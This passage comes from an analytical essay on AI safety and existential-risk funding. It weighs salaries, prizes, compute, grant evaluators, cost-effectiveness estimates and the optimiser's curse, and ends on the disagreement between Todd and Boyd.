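|---|---|---|---|
| None | $300,000 | 200 | No extra leaders |
| 0.5% | $238,000 | 252 | $577,000 |
| 1% | $212,000 | 283 | $362,000 |
| 2% | $189,000 | 317 | $255,000 |

Each additional leader costs more than their own salary because the existing 200 also get a rise. In the first row, the funder has spent all its money and the field does the same amount of work as before. A funder can therefore spend its overhang without doing any good, so total spending is a poor way to tell whether the overhang has ended.

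The case for paying more is strongest if able people are staying in industry because nonprofit salaries are much lower. A project leader who produces $1 million worth of good a year is worth hiring at $577,000, provided the money has no better use. However, estimates quoted by Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, suggest that up to 2,800 Anthropic employees have holdings worth more than $10 million. A salary of $238,000 is unlikely to attract them, but some may no longer need a salary. If even 50 of them left to run safety projects, the IPO would increase the supply of project leaders as well as funding.

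The case against high pay is that it may attract the wrong people. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* quotes a warning from April 2022, during the previous boom, about applicants who pretended to share the movement's aims because grants were easy to get. At the time, one programme offered $50,000 scholarships with no conditions. A funder that can't distinguish these applicants from committed ones would employ more than 200 people but might get little extra work done. Checking applicants more carefully takes time from grant evaluators, who are already scarce.

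A commenter under the post suggested asking applicants to show that they had already done something new about the problem, such as detailed research. This would discourage people who only want the money, but it would also exclude anyone who can't afford to work unpaid first. The commenter also pointed out that unfamiliar projects by untested people often offer the largest gains, but are the hardest to evaluate and the easiest to fake.

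#### Prizes

A prize lets a funder pay for a result without deciding beforehand who can produce it. In 1996, the Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for a privately built craft that could carry people to space twice within two weeks. The prize cost nothing until a team won it in 2004. By then, 26 teams had spent more than $100 million between them, and a conventional grant-maker would not have known about some of them.

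Funders can make a similar promise to buy a product. In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to subsidise pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries if manufacturers met set standards. The same approach could work for a pandemic vaccine, a cheap protective mask or a better way to detect new pathogens, because a buyer can test whether the product works.

Rules for a prize in AI safety are much harder to write than rules for one in spaceflight. A funder can observe whether a spacecraft has flown, but not whether a research result has reduced the chance of extinction by a basis point. It could reward something measurable, such as finding hidden faults in an AI model, but competitors would then concentrate on that measure whether or not it reduced the risk. Prizes also attract teams that duplicate one another's work, and if the best competitors come from existing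 safety organisations, those organisations lose them. If nobody wins, the prize money remains unspent.

#### Computing for automated research

Computing power is the easiest of the three to buy in large amounts. If AI systems can run experiments that would otherwise need trained researchers, each leader can use more money. In the example, 200 leaders who each use $150,000 worth of computing a year would use up the idle $30 million without new hires. If each could use $1.5 million worth, they would need $330 million a year, including their own salaries, and the field would be short of money again.

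Buying more automated research works only if research leaders can direct it well. Somebody still has to choose the questions and decide whether to believe the answers. If a leader has time to check $50,000 worth of automated experiments and a funder pays for $150,000 worth, $100,000 worth goes unchecked. Mistakes are especially dangerous in safety research because a developer might release a model because of a false result. AI systems could check one another's work, but a funder can't assume those checks are reliable when the research is about whether such systems can be trusted.

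Funders also have a reason to save some of the money until better systems for automating research exist, unless developers are likely to build a dangerous system first. A funder who expects a dangerous system soon should accept less reliable automated research now than a funder who expects one in twenty years.

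## Projects missing from cost-effectiveness tables

Existential-risk work is short of both people who can run projects and people who can judge them. This matters for Boyd's last reply to Todd, because a funder that has paid for every project in its league table still does not know whether worthwhile projects remain outside it.

### Why a project may not be listed

A project can be missing from a cost-effectiveness table because nobody has thought of it, because nobody has assessed it, or because whoever assessed it kept the result private. Coming up with new projects takes inventive people and assessing known ones takes evaluators, but adding private results only takes someone willing to publish them.

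Cost-effectiveness tables can't include projects nobody has thought of, but some of these can be identified in hindsight. *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (Mendel 2025) gives an example. Jake Mendel, who makes grants for technical AI safety research at Coefficient Giving, was asked for $10,000 by a researcher, Jason Gross, to pay for computing. Mendel encouraged him to think bigger, and their conversations led to a $1 million grant and then to Theorem, a company that works on proving mathematically that software does what it should. Gross and a colleague say they would have been very unlikely to attempt something so ambitious without the grant. Theorem later raised money at a high valuation, which is evidence of commercial promise but not of how much existential risk the company will avert.

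More often, people know that a project is needed but nobody has offered to run it. A Coefficient Giving grant-maker who posts as lukeprog wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025) that perhaps most of the activities that would make advanced AI go better have no significant project working on them. His examples included policy advice in important but neglected countries and better specifications of how AI models should behave. Six months later, in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog 2026), he wrote that dozens of new projects still needed to start, including a credible scorecard of AI companies and more specialised outside auditors. An evaluator can't estimate the cost-effectiveness of such a project with any confidence, because it depends so much on who runs it.

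Other proposals are written and budgeted, but funders lack the time to evaluate them. Julian Hazell worked at Coefficient Giving for two and a half years. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell 2026), he recalls that his team had no time to evaluate some proposals properly, so it regularly rejected or delayed ones that were plausibly above its funding bar. He also found that a week's shallow study of a neglected area could turn up exciting opportunities. The blogger thezvi, who has recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he struggled to find worthy applications in 2021, but by 2024 had more promising ones than he could seriously investigate.

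Private assessments, such as Zhang's unnamed project and Kwa's unpublished prices, are harder to count. Hazell says many of the most impressive results he knows of are too sensitive to describe. Coefficient Giving doesn't publish all its grants, and the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) reports finding no total for non-public grants in AI safety.

This secrecy makes it hard for other donors to interpret a gap in a charity's budget. Coefficient Giving may have judged that extra money for the charity would fall below its bar, or it may not have looked at the charity for a year. A commenter under lukeprog's post suggested that Coefficient Giving tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which of these applied to each applicant. This would save work without requiring anyone to assess new projects.

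### The estimates that exist

Few published estimates give both a project's cost and the existential risk it would avert, and in most that do, the figure for risk is an assumption.

The best-known biosecurity estimate, which Thorstad re-examined, is by Millett and Snyder-Beattie. They assumed that $250 billion would cut the risk by 1%, which they meant to be conservative. In his comparison of causes, Lifland applied this to Ord's 3% risk from engineered pandemics. A hundredth of 3% is three basis points, so each basis point costs about $83 billion, or $104,000 for each life saved among people alive today. Lifland then used his own judgement to lower this about a hundredfold, to $1,000 per life, partly because the original estimate was conservative and partly because the same work would also prevent smaller pandemics.

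For AI, Lifland started from an 80,000 Hours estimate, by then several years old, that another $100 million a year could reduce the risk by 1%. He guessed that the spending would last 30 years, for a total of $3 billion. He wasn't sure whether "1%" meant a hundredth of the risk or a full percentage point, and he chose a hundredth. With Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI, that gives a reduction of ten basis points, at $300 million per basis point. With a full percentage point, the cost would be $30 million per basis point. He knew of no numerical estimate for nuclear war, so he adapted the one for biosecurity.

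Jason Matheny made an early estimate of the cost-effectiveness of asteroid defense in 2007. In his example, a $20 billion system to detect and deflect asteroids halves a one-in-a-million risk of extinction this century. Because he counted 1.6 million years of humanity's future, the system costs $2.50 per year of life saved.

| Project | Assumed cost and effect | Price of a basis point |
|---|---|---|
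| AI safety research so far (Sempere) | Cost of the field divided by a guess at the risk averted | $27 million (median) |
| More AI safety work (Lifland) | $3 billion removes a hundredth of a 10% risk | $300 million |
| Biosecurity (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, with Ord's risk) | $250 billion removes a hundredth of a 3% risk | $83 billion |
| Asteroid defence (Matheny) | $20 billion removes half of a one-in-a-million risk | $4 trillion |

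The asteroid estimate has the firmest evidence in the table, because astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but its price is by far the highest. That price falls within only one of the ceilings based on Thorstad's examples, the $10 trillion one, which assumes that the world becomes much safer after this century. A funder that considered only well-evidenced projects might therefore miss the cheapest ones.

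Researchers have also studied resilient foods, which people could produce if a nuclear winter blocked out the sun. David Denkenberger and colleagues, using models based partly on a survey of risk researchers, found that work on these foods was probably more cost-effective than AI safety. Denkenberger runs ALLFED, a nonprofit that does this work, so readers may want a second opinion. A commenter under Lifland's comparison wrote that such analyses generally assumed logarithmic returns. In these analyses, AI safety and resilient foods would save present lives more cheaply than GiveWell's charities, but only for the first $3 billion or so of AI safety and the first few hundred million dollars of food work. Sempere thought ALLFED's research was difficult to model, because it helps only if people hear of it in a crisis and others act on it.

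Boyd's own research on refuges, with Nick Wilson, ranks islands such as Australia, New Zealand and Iceland by how well they might preserve a population through a pandemic or a nuclear winter. It doesn't give a price per basis point. To estimate one, a funder would still need to know what it could pay for on those islands and how much difference that would make.

### Why estimates are rare and unreliable

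After ruling out randomised trials, Sempere considered what evaluators could measure instead. They might compare places where a group lobbied for a safety law with places where it didn't, but most groups have made too few attempts for that. A fellowship programme has more cases to study. Evaluators could compare applicants just above and just below its cut-off, since they should be about equally able, to see whether the fellowship changed what they did next. They would still have to guess how much any change in someone's career reduced the risk.

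Another method is to multiply the chances of success at each step. For example, a research project might have a 10% chance of producing a useful result and a 10% chance that AI companies then adopt it, and adoption might have a 0.1% chance of preventing an extinction that would otherwise happen. The project would then reduce extinction risk by a tenth of a basis point. If each chance is really a third as large, the reduction is 27 times smaller. Sempere warned that an evaluator who makes estimates like this may fail to convince other people, and may not even trust the result.

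Cost-effectiveness estimates can also count the same effect twice. When two funders pay for a project that needed both, each may claim the whole effect. Sempere suggested reducing an estimate in proportion to the number of people whose help the project required.

Most grant-makers avoid these problems by using expert judgement or checklists that award points. Sempere disliked checklists because a project with twice the points isn't necessarily twice as valuable. Expert judgement can work well if the experts are good, but it doesn't produce a table that outsiders can check.

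#### Overestimates at the top

Overrated projects move up a ranked list, so errors in the estimates don't cancel out. If estimates are typically wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, the highest estimate among ten equally good projects will typically be about 5 times too high, and the highest among a thousand will be about 35 times too high. This is known as the optimiser's curse. As a funder adds many rough estimates to its table, the projects at the top will look better and better, even if it has found none that are actually better.

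The usual correction is to move each estimate towards the value of a typical project. If real projects typically differ by a factor of 3 and estimates are typically wrong by a factor of 10, a project rated at 100 times the typical value is probably only about 2.3 times as good as a typical one. If more careful work reduced the typical error to a factor of 3, a project with the same rating would probably be about 10 times as good as a typical one. So a few careful assessments may help a funder more than a long list of quick ones.

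### When an assessment is worth its cost

Let F be the cost of a project, v the good it does per dollar, b the funding bar, and e the cost of assessing it. A funder that won't pay for the project unassessed can spend F on something else at the bar. The assessment helps only if it reveals that v is above b, in which case the funder gains F × (v − b). But the money for the assessment could also have done e × b of good at the bar. The funder should therefore assess the project if

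F × E[max(v − b, 0)] > e × b.

E is the average over the values the funder thinks v might have. Values below the bar count as zero because the funder would turn the project down.

For example, suppose a project costs $1 million and has a 5% chance of being five times as good as the bar, but otherwise falls below it. A success would do as much good as $5 million spent at the bar, which is $4 million more than the project costs. A 5% chance of that gain is worth $200,000, so the funder should pay up to that amount for the assessment.

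A lower bar justifies more searching, because the funder gains more from finding a good project and gives up less by spending money on evaluators. In the next table, the same $1 million project has a 5% chance of producing 5 units of good per dollar and otherwise produces nothing.

| Bar, in units per dollar | Most the funder should pay for an assessment |
|---|---|
| 2 | $75,000 |
| 1 | $200,000 |
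| 0.5 | $450,000 |
| 0.25 | $950,000 |

If the bar drops below 0.25, the project is worth funding without an assessment, since 5% of 5 units is 0.25. An assessment then helps only by saving the funder from paying for a dud, and the limit stays at $950,000.

Real evaluators also make mistakes. If they wrongly approved a tenth of the useless projects in the original example, their work would be worth at most $105,000 instead of $200,000, and less if some of those projects do harm. One commenter thought a past grant to OpenAI by Coefficient Giving looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight, and saw it as a reason to be careful.

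On the other hand, F should include the money a project may be able to use later. The mentoring programme MATS began as a side project of some students and received its first grant, of $250,000, in 2019. At the odds above, that grant alone would have justified spending $50,000 on an assessment, whereas a chance to spend $20 million on the programme would have justified spending $4 million. MATS now takes around 100 people at a time, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2025), but it didn't look exceptional at first, so a careful evaluator might have given it poor odds. Funders also tell this story because MATS succeeded, while other students' side projects from 2019 have been forgotten.

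#### What an evaluator's hour costs

An evaluator's time can be worth far more than her pay. If she directs $30 million a year to projects 50% better than the bar, she does as much extra good as $15 million spent at the bar. Over 2,000 working hours, that is $7,500 an hour. A $25,000 proposal with the same odds as the $1 million project would justify $5,000 of assessment, or 40 minutes of her time. This may be why small proposals wait so long at large foundations, and why the Long-Term Future Fund spends only about an hour on each grant.

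Lightcone Commons, a platform that lets several donors share evaluators, sets a price for evaluation. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (thezvi 2026), one of the evaluators says they receive 2% of the money they direct. If 20 applicants ask for $1 million each and only one deserves it, the fee is $20,000, or $1,000 per application. That is far below the $200,000 the rule allows. An evaluator also earns nothing for correctly rejecting the other 19.

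The rule also depends on a forecast of the bar. The first question in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen 2026) is how likely AI companies are to lose, say, 80% of their value within two years. Such a crash would shrink many donors' funds and raise the bar. If the bar doubled from 1 to 2 units, the most that an assessment in the table could be worth would fall from $200,000 to $75,000.

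### Does searching find good projects?

If many good projects are missing from the list, a funder that hires more people to look for them should be able to spend more without lowering its bar. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team made $40 million in grants in 2024 and expected to make over $140 million in 2025, while tripling its staff. Mendel reported that the team thought its impact per dollar had stayed "about the same". With a fixed list of projects and logarithmic returns, spending 3.5 times as much would have lowered the bar by a factor of 3.5.

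This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The team was judging its own work in a post meant to attract job applicants, and it gave no measurements. Many of the 2025 grants had barely begun. Estimates are often wrong by a factor of 10, so the team could easily have failed to notice that its bar had halved. Applications may also have improved for other reasons, such as growing public interest in AI. And Coefficient Giving admitted it had spent too slowly in 2024, so the team may have started with a backlog of good projects.

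In a comment under Mendel's post, one of his colleagues described more concretely what an extra person adds. Mendel knew more than the colleague did about theory and interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), so he wrote better descriptions of the research the team wanted, which brought in better proposals. He could also judge proposals faster and was more comfortable defending unusual ones.

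Peter Favaloro, who had earlier worked on Open Philanthropy's support for GiveWell, agreed that a shortage of grant-makers had held back technical AI safety funding. But when his team looked for what it was missing, it was surprised by how few projects were both excellent and ready to start. This gives some reason to doubt that the missing projects were simply waiting for an evaluator. His account fits Mendel's if grant-makers helped create many of the new projects. Mendel says he spends most of his time encouraging better proposals, not choosing among the ones he has.

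Spending has grown even faster since then. The totals in Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) cover technical AI safety, security and efforts to expand the field, a broader range than Mendel's figures cover.

| Year | Technical AI safety, security and expanding the field | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
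| 2026 | On track for over $1 billion | More than $150 million by September |

Much of the new money is going into very large grants. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, and its staff recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research and $68 million for Epoch AI. A funder can spend more by giving a known organisation a larger budget, without finding any new projects, so the growth in spending doesn't show that searching has uncovered many. Coefficient Giving still says that staff time is the main limit on its work, and that it expects to refuse some good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets.

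GiveWell's growth in 2026 is better evidence, though from global health, because most of that growth has to come from projects above the old bar. GiveWell says its larger research team can now evaluate programmes it lacked the capacity to study a few years ago. GiveWell can also draw on trials, which existential-risk funders can't.

### Are there too few evaluators?

In March 2026, Hazell guessed that between 30 and 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants full time, or perhaps 70 to 90 including managers and advisers. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. If 45 people direct $1 billion a year, each directs about $22 million on average. Coefficient Giving (2026) was looking for more than ten grant-makers and senior generalists that spring. According to lukeprog, a new grant-maker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first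 year, and without that person the money would usually go unspent for another year.

Some readers were unconvinced. Marcus Abramovitch calculated that if there were 50 evaluators and 1,400 people working on AI safety, each evaluator would have only 28 people to consider, or about three organisations. Many of those people work for companies or governments and don't need grants. A Coefficient Giving grant-maker replied that the relevant number is how many people could work on AI safety if somebody funded them. Abramovitch answered that this number would include nearly everyone alive. Neither ratio is enough to decide whether another evaluator is worth hiring, because she would have to find projects sufficiently better than those at the funding bar.

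The writer Scott Alexander named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million. He also asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't copy the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which moves millions of dollars with temporary evaluators who work for a month or two. In reply, lukeprog said that some organisations could do good with more money, but not enough to clear the current bar. Others wanted a wider range of donors. A third group was waiting for staff to look at them again, and more evaluators would help only that group.

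A funder could also investigate projects less thoroughly. Hazell thought AI safety funders were already doing this, and Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. Quicker decisions reduce e in the rule but let more bad projects through. That is reasonable when the bar is low and mistakes are harmless, but not when a bad project could raise the risk.

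### Asking for projects

Funders can also invite people to propose missing projects. In early 2022, Zhang suggested a "0.01% Fund" for projects that could each reduce existential risk by at least 0.01 percentage points for $100 million to $1 billion. The fund would have given projects, mostly outside AI, between $30,000 and $10 million to get started, and left larger funders to expand the successful ones. Zhang wanted applicants to estimate how much risk they would avert if everything went well, because none of the proposals he had seen included such an estimate.

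The price would also have to cover the projects that failed. If the fund gave 100 projects $1 million each, and one of them succeeded and then needed $100 million to avert a basis point, the full price would be $200 million. If only one in 1,000 succeeded, it would be $1.1 billion, just outside Zhang's range.

Zhang recognised that asking for numbers would attract inflated ones, and that the fund's projects might together claim to have saved ten Earths. He argued that evaluators would improve with practice, that mistakes do little harm when a project is just starting, and that people also exaggerate when they describe their projects only in words. By September 2022 he had no real plans to start the fund, so his idea remains untested.

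Later calls have tried to bring ideas and people together. *What's wrong with grantmaking* describes the Launch Sequence, an open call by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which accepts good ideas even from people who don't expect to carry them out. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* looks for founders to take on important problems that "no one owns". Calls like these can produce more ideas, but reading the replies takes staff time. Coefficient Giving closed its open call on AI governance so that its staff could spend more time looking for founders themselves.

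### What Todd and Boyd still disagree about

Boyd's advice to pay for more analyses partly supports Todd. If assessments are worth their cost, a funder that has funded every project in its table can still spend money well on them. But assessments would use little of the money. Sixty evaluators at $250,000 each would cost $15 million a year, so a funder with $1 billion left over would spend only 1.5% of it annually. Todd can count the projects the evaluators will find later because his ranking covers several decades, whereas Boyd counts only projects the funder knows enough about to support now.

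They also differ on how much a lower funding bar helps, since Boyd's funder can't tell a project that yields 0.1 utils per dollar from one that yields nothing until someone has assessed both.

Searching may eventually stop being worthwhile too. Once evaluators have examined the most promising ideas, the chance that the next $1 million project is five times as good as the bar might fall from 5% to 0.1%. The project would then justify only $4,000 of assessment, and if a proper assessment costs $20,000, the funder should skip it. A few excellent projects might still exist among thousands that nobody will ever examine. Todd could count these as worthwhile projects that remain, although Boyd could say that none of them is worth the cost of finding.
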